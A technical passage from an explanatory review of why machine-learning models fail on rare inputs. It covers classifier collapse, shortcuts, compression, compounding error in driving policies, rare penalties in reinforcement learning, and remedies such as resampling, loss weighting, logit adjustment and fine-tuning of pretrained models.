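πₖ × (average features of class k) − (1/c) × (average features of all inputs)

The second term is the same for every class. If there are 1,000 classes and one of them makes up one input in 100,000, the shared term has 100 times the weight of that class's own term. The directions for all such rare classes therefore move in almost the same way at first. This doesn't explain why the directions would stay together after long training, which is what Fang and colleagues studied.

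Collapse makes the model confuse rare classes with each other more than their appearance would justify, and this pattern of errors is recognisable. An engineer can check for it by measuring the angles between the rare classes' directions in the last layer. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal features as input, to see whether those features still distinguish the rare classes. If they do, the fault is in the last layer.

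### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that gives the right answer in common cases and the wrong one in rare cases, like the chest drains in the X-rays of collapsed lungs that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied.

Vasudeva and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut by giving each handwritten digit its own colour in 99% of the training images. A classifier that used only colour would be right on 99% of those images, so also learning the digits' shapes could raise its training accuracy by at most one percentage point. Colour also accounted for the strongest patterns of variation in the images, and gradient descent tends to learn such patterns first.

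The team trained a small network with Muon and with two other optimisers closer to gradient descent and sign descent. With all three, the network reached nearly perfect accuracy on digits in their usual colours. On digits in the opposite colours, it improved early in training with Muon but took much longer with the other two. The choice of optimiser can therefore affect how long a network depends on a shortcut, at least in a case as simple as this one.

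Training error may not reveal a shortcut. A large network can use colour for the 99% and memorise the exceptions, so its training error is low on both, but it would then fail on a new digit in an unusual colour. The better check is to change only the suspected feature, for example by recolouring the test digits, and see whether the answers change. If nobody can edit the inputs convincingly, as with chest drains, a team can compare accuracy on cases with and without the feature.

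Both checks require someone to suspect the right feature, and identifying it may take a close look at the errors. If every training example has the shortcut, no change of optimiser or model size will reliably remove it, because nothing in the data shows that the shortcut is wrong.

### Compression

A model can also lose its ability to handle rare inputs after training, when engineers compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Pruning removes parameters, usually the ones that seem least important, and quantization stores parameters with less precision.

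*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared image classifiers before and after compression. Models with very different numbers of parameters had similar overall accuracy, but their behaviour diverged considerably on a narrow subset of the images, which pruning affected much more than the rest.

The earlier example with two tasks shows why an average can hide such losses. Suppose a network has learned the five highest-ranked features and engineers have to remove one. Removing the rare task's only feature would raise the average error least. The network would still eliminate 82% of the average error, down from 85%, but it would lose everything it had learned about the rare task. Real pruning methods measure importance in various ways, so they won't always remove the rare features first.

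Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) studied this risk for medical images in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. They tested four pruning methods on two data sets with rare conditions, removing up to 95% of the parameters. They found that whether explanations of the models' predictions remained reliable after pruning depended mainly on the pruning method. They recommend judging compressed models by more than aggregate performance.

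A team should run the frequency-stratified test on both the original model and the compressed one, and examine every input on which they disagree. Testing only the original would miss any failures that compression introduced into the version users will receive.

### From symptom to cause

Retraining only the last layer is a useful test because it takes little compute and leaves the features unchanged. An engineer freezes the rest of the model, retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each class, and tests the model on new rare inputs. If accuracy recovers, the model had already learned the features it needed, and the same procedure can also serve as a remedy. If accuracy stays low, the features may be missing, or there may be too few rare examples to retrain the layer well. A probe has the same limitation, so both methods need rare examples that the engineer has set aside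 for testing.

A model can fail on rare inputs for several reasons at once. A small model trained with SGD might learn a rare class too slowly and also lack the capacity to learn it well, so changing only the optimiser would raise accuracy on that class a little before it levelled off. Engineers should therefore change one thing at a time and repeat each training run from different random starting points, because accuracy on a few rare examples can vary a lot between runs.

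| Symptom | Test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training error on the tail is high but still falling | Train for longer, or change the optimiser | Slow optimiser |
| Training error on the tail is high and has levelled off | Retrain at greater width; the error falls | Too little capacity |
| Error on a rare kind falls after each exposure and then rises again | Spread the same examples more evenly, or retrain at greater width; the error falls | Interference |
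| The model confuses rare classes with each other | Probe the features, then retrain only the last layer; both distinguish the classes | Collapse in the last layer |
| The model confuses rare classes, and a probe can't distinguish them either | Retrain at greater width or with another optimiser | Features that the model never learned or that have merged |
| Training error on the tail is low, but test error is high | Change the suspected feature in test inputs; the answers change | Shortcut |
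| Training error on the tail is low, test error is high, and no shortcut turns up | Add varied examples of the same kind; test error falls | Memorisation of too few examples |
| Failures appear only in the released version | Compare the original and compressed models on the same rare inputs | Compression |

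## Why rare situations are harder for a policy than for a classifier

A policy's mistakes affect its next input, while a classifier's don't. If a self-driving car drifts towards the kerb, its cameras record a view that careful drivers seldom produce, so the training data contain few examples of it. A policy can therefore encounter rare inputs through its own errors as well as through rare events, such as a motorcyclist falling in the road.

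### Compounding error

The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning. Engineers record an expert's actions and train a network to predict them from the inputs, much as they would train a classifier. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from the network's errors can grow with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose a run has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in those states. The chance that it makes any mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake it may be in unfamiliar states, and in the worst case every remaining step, of which there are at most T, costs the full 1.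 So

extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

With an error rate ε of 0.001, a classifier makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 inputs and 0.2 in 200. A policy with the same error rate that never recovers from its first mistake spends an average of about 4.9 steps failing in a 100-step run and about 18.8 in a 200-step run, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of failing steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite examples in which the cost does grow this fast. But the cost is much lower if mistakes are easy to correct. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road u is small, while beside a cliff it can be close to T. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states it visits, the extra cost is at most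 uTε. With u equal to 5, that is 0.5 for the 100-step run. Behaviour cloning doesn't guarantee this result, because it only reduces errors in the expert's states, so the policy may never have learned a correction that the expert would find easy.

The T² bound also takes ε as given, although longer demonstrations contain more data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the cost grows at most linearly with T if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the network can represent the expert's behaviour using the same parameters at every step. Training must also use the log loss, which is larger when the network gives the expert's action less probability. Under these conditions, the chance of departing from the expert at any point in a run depends on the number of demonstrations, not their length. This result helps less in rare situations,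 because few demonstrations contain any particular one.

These results count each action as right or wrong, but a steering angle is never exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for actions like this, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. The learner doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its actions, and a correction that would steady one plausible system can destabilise another.

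That proof describes a worst case for policies that react smoothly to the current state. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the system they had built for the proof, the errors of ordinary behaviour cloning compounded badly. Applying no control at all eventually did better than every learned policy. The best learned policies committed to four or eight actions at a time, which is called action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that chunking limits compounding error in benign environments. In less benign environments, engineers also need to change the data, for example by disturbing the expert's controls during demonstrations so that the recordings include corrections.

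### What driving logs leave out

A log records only one of the acceptable actions, as in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example of the slow lorry, so a network can average different drivers' choices. Suppose a box lies in the road, and half of drivers pass 1.5 metres to its left and half 1.5 metres to its right. A network that minimises squared error will steer straight at the box, because the average squared error of that path is 2.25 square metres, compared with 4.5 for always passing on the left.

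Networks that output several candidate paths can avoid this averaging if they have enough examples of each choice. A rare scene may have only one recording, which doesn't show whether the driver could safely have done something else.

Logs also contain few failures, because good drivers avoid them. Liu and Feng put the crash rate for average US drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. They argue that the learner needs recordings of near misses, where the driver avoided a collision, as well as crashes. Both become rarer as driving improves. Liu and Feng describe a "dilemma zone" in which self-driving cars are not yet safe enough for wide deployment, but their developers need wide deployment to collect the events that would make the cars safer.

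### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng call the general problem the curse of rarity. The events of interest are so improbable that most available data contain very little information about them. Liu and Feng make this precise using the gradient, which determines how each parameter changes during training.

Let Y be the gradient that one example gives for one parameter, and let p be the probability that an example is of a rare, safety-critical kind. Liu and Feng assume that normal examples contribute zero on average. An engineer can then estimate the true average gradient, μ, in two ways. One is to average Y over all n examples. The other is to replace Y with zero for every normal example before averaging. Both are right on average, but if Y² is also independent of whether an example is rare, then

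variance with normal examples ≥ (1/p) × variance without them

The variance per example is E[Y²] − μ² with normal examples included and pE[Y²] − μ² without them. The second is at most p times the first.

Liu and Feng write 1/p as 10ʳ, where r is the "rarity" of the event, and say that the variance can grow exponentially with rarity. Because r is a logarithm, this growth is milder than "exponentially" suggests, and halving p only doubles the ratio between the two variances.

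To see how the ratio affects training, suppose every rare example has a gradient of +1, and normal examples have +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average gradient is then p, the fraction of examples that are rare. If p is one in 1,000, the noise in an average over n examples is about 1/√n, so it takes a million examples to reduce the noise to the size of the true average. If the gradients of normal examples are set to zero, a thousand examples are enough. The number of examples the ordinary estimate needs therefore grows as 1/p², as in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument.

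The theorem's two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Early in training, the network is still learning ordinary driving from normal examples, so their average contribution is not zero. Later, a network that drives well in ordinary conditions usually gets small gradients from them, so the noise is weaker than the theorem assumes. Both assumptions could hold approximately if the labels or rewards stay noisy throughout training. Liu and Feng say that the assumptions mainly simplify the theory and need not hold exactly. But assuming that normal examples contribute zero on average also excludes cases where features learned from common inputs help with rare ones.

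Driving makes the problem worse because a scene has many variables, and combinations of common conditions can be very rare. If a situation is dangerous only when ten independent variables, such as the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles, each fall in a particular quarter of their range, its probability is about one in a million. Sequences of errors are rarer still. Liu and Feng point out that misclassifying an object in one video frame is often harmless, while misclassifying it in many frames in a row can cause a crash.

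This makes it hard to apply the theorem's remedy of training only on the rare examples, because someone must first define which combinations and sequences are critical. Liu and Feng treat that definition as an open problem.

### Rare penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Suppose a risky action earns 0.5 points more per episode (one complete run) than the safe alternative, but has a 0.0001 chance of causing a crash with a reward of −10,000. The crash contributes an average of −1 per episode, so the risky action is worse by 0.5 points on average.

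About 90% of 1,000-episode batches contain no crash (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and in those batches the risky action looks better by 0.5. About 9% contain exactly one crash, which makes the risky action look worse by 9.5. Over many batches the average update favours the safe action, but about nine in ten individual updates favour the risky one. Measuring the average contribution of crashes to within about 0.1 takes around a million episodes.

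Capping penalties at −1,000 to keep training stable can also make the problem permanent. The crash then contributes only −0.1 per episode on average, so the policy will learn to prefer the risky action however much data it gets.

Liu and Feng apply their theorem to two standard types of method. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, using estimates of how good its actions were. If the only reward is a penalty for crashing, most actions should have no effect on the update, but errors in the estimates still add noise. Deep Q-networks learn to predict the value of each action and choose the one with the highest predicted value. Their predictions may be accurate on average but still cause bad choices in the few states that can lead to a crash.

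Importance sampling shows a learner rare events more often without misjudging their frequency. Frank, Mannor and Precup proposed using it during reinforcement learning. It requires a simulator in which engineers can change the event's probability, say from 0.0001 to 0.1. They then weight each outcome by its true probability divided by its simulated probability. A crash with a reward of −10,000 is multiplied by 0.001 and counts as −10, and because a tenth of the episodes contain a crash, the average is still −1. The standard deviation per episode falls from 100 to 3, so 1,000 episodes give an estimate as precise as about 1.1 million would without importance sampling. Without the weights, the policy would learn as though one episode in ten ended in a crash, and it might become too cautious to be useful.

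The weights are accurate only if the engineers' probabilities are. If the crash is really twice as likely as they believe, their estimate of the expected harm from it is half what it should be. Weights for independent variables also multiply. If changing the distribution of one variable raises the average squared weight by a factor of 1.2, changing ten raises it about sixfold and changing a hundred about 80-million-fold. A few simulated episodes then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng note that this growth has mostly limited importance sampling of driving to simple scenarios.

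### Benchmarks of rare driving situations

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 twenty-second segments from Waymo's driving logs. They searched the logs with hand-written rules and a language model that can process images. In a check on 6.4 million miles of driving, this search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then accepted about 30% of those miles, leaving 0.03% of the total.

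The segments cover eleven categories, including construction zones, cyclists and debris on the road. Together they make up about one mile in 3,000, whereas Liu and Feng put the average US driver's crash rate at about one in 500,000 miles. The benchmark therefore tests systems on unusual driving, most of which is far more common than a crash.

Several responses to a hazard can be right, so human raters choose three possible five-second paths from the moment it becomes visible. They score each path from 0 to 10, deducting two points for a major fault, such as a danger or a late reaction, and one for a minor fault, such as unnecessary braking. At least one path must score 6 or more. The system under test then plans its own path, which earns the score of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At higher speeds, it must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways of the rated path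 after three seconds, and within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways after five.

Outside these limits the score is

rated score × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the distance from the rated path divided by the limit, using whichever direction is worse. A plan 20% beyond the limit of a 10-point path scores 6.3. The benchmark takes the best match among the three paths, averages the results for three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

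This is fairer than measuring the distance to the one recorded path, and the two measures agreed only loosely across 19 submitted systems. But because scores can't go below 4, they don't show how bad the worst plans are. A plan that would hit a pedestrian can score the same as a harmless plan that resembles none of the raters' paths. A system could average 8.1 by scoring 8.1 on every scene, or by scoring about 8.6 on 90% of scenes and 4 on the rest.

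Scores on the hidden test set have risen slowly. *Poutine* (2025) won the 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99. The larger model in *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079, and *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 8.110. The highest of these published results is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). Their system uses Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans. Because this reasoning is sometimes wrong or misleading, a small controller adjusts how strongly the reasoning affects the plan.

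Sun and colleagues built a system that checks the full-resolution camera image along each candidate path before choosing one. A pedestrian 40 metres away covers only a small part of the image, and a planner can lose that detail when it compresses the whole scene into a short summary. Their system scored 0.33 points higher than their reproduction of an earlier planner that used only the summary.

These scores may be near the limit of what the benchmark can measure, since the recorded drives score only 8.13, according to *Poutine*. That figure isn't from the hidden test set, though, so it doesn't show that the best systems match the recorded driving. An early version of Poutine scored 8.12 on the same data but 7.91 on the hidden test set.

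The average also hides lower scores on the benchmark's harder scenes. The smaller DriveMA model scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on "Spotlight", a category of challenging scenes that Waymo selected by hand.

All these scores are for a single five-second plan, which the car never carries out, so they don't measure compounding error. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a low error on demonstrations doesn't guarantee success once the policy is in control. Seo and Joa also tested their system in a simulator that redraws the camera view as the car moves. Their system passed 262 of 300 scenes, compared with 252 for the unmodified model, and at-fault collisions fell from 13 to 7. They ran each scene only once per system, so chance could explain much of the difference.

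### Practising recovery

Engineers can reduce compounding error by training a policy on the states that its own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues introduced the standard method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
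4. Add the answers to the training set, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

With enough rounds of DAgger, the extra loss grows in proportion to T instead of T², if mistakes are recoverable and the network can learn the expert's answers. DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*

Asking an expert about every state takes a lot of the expert's time, and letting a bad driving policy run on a public road is dangerous. *InfraVLA* (2026), which presents a robot navigation system, let a supervisor take over once the robot had left the demonstrated path, and kept only the recording of the return to that path. It collected these recordings only in situations that were new to the model, because the model's earlier training already included plenty of ordinary driving.

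Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, train a policy to return to the demonstrated path without new recordings. They alter the robot's measured position in existing demonstrations and require only the later part of its planned movement to match the original. The earlier part is unconstrained, so the network learns its own way back to the path. On 51 simulated manipulation tasks, this made three types of policy more robust.

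Such practice helps with states that the policy's own errors produce, but much less with situations that are rare in the world. If one drive in a million includes a fallen motorcyclist, a policy practising on ordinary roads will almost never encounter one. Engineers can stage the scene in a simulator, but only if someone thinks of it.

More capable models may need less practice. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and suggest that models with broad knowledge could reason about situations missing from their driving data. The Waymo results are some evidence for this. A version of Poutine trained only on driving data from another collection still scored 7.74 on Waymo's scenes. Seo and Joa used Alpamayo without changing its parameters, although its developers had trained it for a different vehicle and camera layout.

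Both results show that driving skill can transfer to unfamiliar data, but neither measures recovery from a mistake. A direct test would start stronger and weaker models from the same off-course positions in a simulator and count how often each returned safely to its route.

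## Reweighting, resampling and adjusting the decision

Once a team knows why its classifier fails on rare inputs, the easiest remedies use the data it already has. The team can make rare examples count for more in training, or leave training alone and change how it turns the classifier's scores into decisions. Either change usually reduces accuracy on common inputs, so the team must first decide which errors it most wants to avoid.

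### Choosing the goal

Suppose 1% of the scans in a training set show a certain tumour, and a model estimates a probability of 0.2 that a new scan shows it. If the goal is average accuracy, the classifier should choose the more probable class, "no tumour". If the model's probabilities are accurate, this choice is correct for four in five such scans.

If every class matters equally, as in class-balanced accuracy, the classifier should divide each class's probability by its prior (its share of the training data) and choose the class with the highest score. For example, if tumours make up 1% of the training data and the classifier gives "tumour" a probability of 0.2, then "tumour" scores 0.2/0.01 = 20 and "no tumour" scores 0.8/0.99 = 0.81, so the answer is "tumour".

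If the goal is the least expected cost, the costs of the two errors decide the matter. Say a missed tumour costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. Answering "no tumour" then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and answering "tumour" has one of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. In general, the classifier should answer "tumour" when its probability is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

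which here is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

The last two rules nearly agree, but only by coincidence. Dividing by the priors flags every scan with a probability above 0.01, which treats a miss as 99 times as costly as a false alarm, whatever the real costs are. If a miss were only three times as costly, the threshold would be 0.25 and this scan would fall below it. A team that can estimate its costs should therefore use them directly. For problems with many classes, *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent rule that picks the class with the highest log w + log p, where p is the class's probability and w is the weight given to getting that class right.

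There is no such simple rule for worst-group accuracy, because the worst group may be a hidden subpopulation within a class. Improving worst-group accuracy usually means changing the training.

### Resampling

Resampling changes how often each class appears in training. Oversampling repeats rare examples, and undersampling discards common ones. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, cover several versions with one formula. If class j has nⱼ examples, the chance of drawing from it is

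nⱼ^q / (n₁^q + n₂^q + …)

If each class is sampled with probability proportional to n^q, where n is its number of examples, q = 1 keeps the natural frequencies and q = 0 makes all classes equally likely. With 990 common examples and 10 rare ones, the rare class supplies 1% of the draws at q = 1, about 9% at q = 1/2, and 50% at q = 0. In a thousand draws at q = 0, each rare example comes up about 50 times, so a network can easily memorise all ten.

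SMOTE, which Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002, avoids exact copies. It places each new example on the line between a rare example x and one of its nearest rare neighbours x′:

new example = x + λ(x′ − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

Creating new examples by blending existing ones is reasonable for tables of measurements, but a blend of two photographs often looks like neither. The new examples also lie between the original ones, so they add little variety.

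Resampling distorts probabilities too, which matters if a doctor reads them as risks. Raising a class from 1% to 50% of the training data multiplies its odds by 99. A patient whose true risk is 1% then gets a predicted risk of 50%, and one whose true risk is 5% gets 84%. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would treat everyone with a true risk above about 0.1%. Weighting the loss by inverse frequency has the same effect. Dividing the predicted odds by 99 undoes the distortion if the model is otherwise accurate, but training a risk model on the natural mix and lowering the decision threshold is simpler.

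### Class weights and margins

Instead of repeating rare examples, engineers can multiply their loss by a weight. The simplest weight for a class with n examples is 1/n. The class-balanced loss uses a milder one, proportional to

(1 − b)/(1 − bⁿ)

This formula treats further examples of a class as increasingly redundant. With b = 0.9999, a class of 10 examples gets about 1,000 times the weight of a class of 100,000, compared with 10,000 times under inverse-frequency weighting. Focal loss weights examples by difficulty instead of class frequency. It multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%.

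A margin loss becomes small only when the correct class's score exceeds the others by a set amount. LDAM (label-distribution-aware margin loss) makes this margin proportional to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of training examples in the class, so a class with 10 examples gets ten times the margin of one with 100,000. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) points out that the margin packs a class's examples more tightly together but doesn't enlarge the region a rare class occupies in feature space.

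Weights can lose their effect as a large network trains. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images that a network classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

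Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, versus 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting points. The 82% is for majority votes of nine networks, which agree more easily than single networks do, but it is still remarkably high for weights that differ so much.

A short calculation shows why. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further by making its scores larger. If an example has weight w and lies a distance m from the decision boundary, and s is the scale of the scores, its loss is roughly

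w e^(−sm) = e^(−(sm − ln w))

A weight of 100 therefore acts like moving the example closer to the boundary by 4.6/s. When s is 5, that is a shift of 0.92, but when s is 500, it is less than 0.01. As s grows, the boundary comes to depend on where the nearest examples lie and hardly at all on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a fuller mathematical account. For the same reason, a fixed margin loses its effect if the scores can grow without limit, so engineers usually apply LDAM to scores with a fixed maximum size.

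Byrd and Lipton restored part of the weighting's effect with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored some of it, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They object that the strength of the weighting then depends on a seemingly unrelated setting. An engineer who uses weights should check that they still affect the predictions at the end of training.

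*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (Rangwani, 2024) reports that when rare classes were given higher weights, training tended to end at a saddle point of those classes' loss, where the loss is level but would still fall in some directions. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each update at a nearby point with a higher loss, helped training leave such points and significantly improved performance on the rare classes.

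### Group-robust optimisation

Class weights can't single out a rare group inside a common class, because every example in the class gets the same weight. Group-robust optimisation divides the data into groups instead, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, …)

where each L is the average loss on one group. In practice, the training program keeps a weight for every group and raises the weights of groups with high losses after each step.

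Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on a group that makes up 95% of the data and 0.8 on the other 5%. A second model has losses of 0.2 and 0.4 on the same groups. The first has the lower average loss, 0.135 against 0.21, but group-robust optimisation would choose the second because its higher group loss is half as large.

The method needs a group label for each training example. If many of a group's class labels are wrong, its loss stays high and training can focus mostly on that group. Once a large network fits every training example, all the group losses are close to zero, and the largest loss no longer identifies the group that will do worst on new inputs. Engineers therefore need to stop training early or regularise strongly.

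### Retraining the last layer

Kang and colleagues asked whether rebalancing improves a network's features or only its last layer. They trained image classifiers under different sampling rules, froze the features, and built new last layers. Natural sampling produced the best features, so the imbalance had mainly harmed the last layer.

Their main remedy is therefore to retrain the last layer on balanced samples, which also helps to diagnose a failure. Ordinary training usually took 90 passes through the data, and the retraining took 10.

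A still cheaper method needs no retraining. After ordinary training, the last layer's weight vectors for common classes tend to be longer than those for rare classes, which raises the common classes' scores. τ-normalisation replaces each vector w with

w / ‖w‖^τ

where ‖w‖ is its length. Setting τ to 1 makes all the vectors equally long, and setting it to 0 leaves them unchanged. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) adopted this method partly because it adds no training cost.

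Neither remedy can supply features that the network never learned.

### Logit adjustment

Dividing by the priors, as in the tumour example, is known as logit adjustment. A classifier's logits f are its raw scores, and they equal log-probabilities up to a constant. Dividing a class's probability by its prior π therefore means subtracting log π from its logit:

choose the class with the highest f − τ log π

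Setting τ to 1 gives the full correction, and lower values give up some balanced accuracy to keep more average accuracy. According to the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), Menon and colleagues proved in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* that the method is consistent for the average per-class error, meaning that this error approaches the lowest achievable value as the model's probabilities approach the true ones.

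Engineers can also build the correction into training by adding τ log π to each logit when computing the loss and leaving it out when the classifier is in use. Because the offset already favours common classes during training, the network can fit the data without favouring them in its own scores. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) presents the two forms of the correction as alternatives, since applying both would correct twice.

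The correction can also adapt the classifier to a new mix of inputs. If 5% of a clinic's patients have the tumour, the classifier divides each class's probability by its old prior, multiplies by the new one and rescales the results to sum to 1. This raises the tumour probability from 0.2 to 0.57.

All this requires accurate probabilities, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses. If the model had given the scan a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.2, dividing by the priors would not have reversed the rejection. A class must also look the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions whether this holds for tail classes, because their few training examples seldom cover the full variety of the class.

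Even then, a fixed offset can't correct every error. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model trained mostly on cats gives these probabilities:

| Photograph | Cat | Leopard | Factor on the leopard's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard, clear view | 56% | 44% | must exceed 1.27 |
| Leopard, distant and partly hidden | 70% | 30% | must exceed 2.33 |
| Cat | 67% | 33% | must stay below 2.03 |

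No single factor gets all three right. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the model's scores favour the cat at least as strongly on some leopard as on some cat. Their method, REPAIR, re-ranks the model's ten highest-scoring classes with a correction that also depends on the input and the competing classes.

They tested it on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 training images per class; iNaturalist 2018, which covers 8,142 species; and GMDB, a collection for diagnosing rare diseases. The scores below count only inputs whose correct class was among the model's top ten. "Rare" means the 80% of classes with the fewest training examples.

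| | Original model | Logit adjustment | REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, rare | 47.4% | 59.5% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet-LT, frequent | 76.7% | 68.1% | 65.7% |
| iNaturalist, rare | 37.5% | 41.7% | 42.2% |
| iNaturalist, frequent | 60.0% | 58.9% | 58.4% |
| GMDB, rare | 62.9% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| GMDB, frequent | 64.7% | 65.1% | 67.4% |

Plain logit adjustment achieved most of the gain on rare classes in all three collections. On RareBench, another rare-disease test, REPAIR's overall accuracy was 85.6%, against 62.5% for logit adjustment. But only 32 cases qualified, and the 95% interval for REPAIR's gain over the best fixed offsets runs from 6 to 31 points.

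Correcting for class imbalance can harm a classifier that doesn't need it. On Places-LT, a collection of scene photographs, the original model was already more accurate on rare classes (46.3%) than on frequent ones (37.9%). Logit adjustment lowered accuracy on the frequent classes to 30.4%, and τ-normalisation lowered it to zero. A team should check accuracy by class frequency before rebalancing.

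### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

For images, starting from a large pretrained model now helps rare classes much more than rebalancing a model trained from scratch. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (Peng, Zhang and Cheung, 2025) lists results for ImageNet-LT, including results for its own method, Sage. The dataset's head classes have more than 100 training images each and its tail classes fewer than 20.

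| Method | Starting point | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining (Kang and colleagues) | From scratch | 58.8% | 26.1% |
| ProCo | From scratch | 68.2% | 38.1% |
| LiVT | From scratch | 73.6% | 41.0% |
| LIFT | CLIP | 81.3% | 73.4% |
| Sage | CLIP | 82.1% | 74.8% |

LiVT and LIFT use the same type of network, yet their tail scores differ by 32 points, so the network's design can't explain the gap. CLIP's pretraining is the most likely reason. The tail classes of ImageNet-LT are rare only because its makers removed most of their images, and CLIP had probably trained on many pictures of the same things. Classes that are also rare in CLIP's training data should benefit less from this pretraining.

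Full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, can damage what a model has already learned about rare classes. LIFT, the method of *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, instead freezes nearly all of CLIP and trains a small number of added parameters with a logit-adjusted loss. Sage also feeds text descriptions of the classes into the image model.

In *LT-Soups*, Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off on versions of CIFAR-100 with different proportions of head and tail classes. Averaged over all versions, light fine-tuning scored 76.4% on tail classes and 84.3% on head classes, while full fine-tuning scored 70.2% and 87.0%. Light fine-tuning did best when most classes were rare.

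They designed their own method to get both benefits. They fine-tune separate models on subsets of the data, one perfectly balanced and the others increasingly uneven, and combine the models' parameters into a single model. They then retrain the last layer on all the data with a logit-adjusted loss. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on classes with more than 100 training images, then on classes with fewer than 20.

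| | Full fine-tuning | Light fine-tuning | LT-Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | 88.1% / 69.3% | 85.2% / 77.1% | 88.2% / 78.0% |
| ImageNet-LT | 79.8% / 63.9% | 80.2% / 71.5% | 81.2% / 70.7% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 75.7% / 75.3% | 72.4% / 81.1% | 76.7% / 78.2% |
| NIH chest X-rays | 43.8% / 20.0% | 43.3% / 25.5% | 42.4% / 30.9% |

(The two papers report slightly different scores for light fine-tuning on ImageNet-LT, so scores are comparable only within each table.)

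LT-Soups was better than light fine-tuning on the tail in two collections and worse in the other two. The X-ray result is the most relevant to medicine but the least certain, because only about 3 of the 20 classes had 100 training images or fewer. Even the best tail score on X-rays is only 31%, probably because X-rays differ so much from the pictures CLIP trained on. An LT-Soups model also takes more work to prepare, with 17 training runs in one experiment, but the finished model needs no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

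Retraining the last layer may add little when the loss already accounts for class frequency. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tried retraining after light fine-tuning on a smaller image collection, and accuracy on classes with 100 training images or fewer went from 73.9% to 73.8%. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that retraining still recovers accuracy on rare classes after such a loss, so the benefit seems to depend on the model and how it was trained.

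### Rare cell types

Identifying a cell's type from its gene activity is a harder test, because some cell types are rare in the body as well as in the data. Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compared six losses on this task. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on three data sets with each loss, using three random seeds per combination, for a total of 162 runs. They counted a class as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training data.

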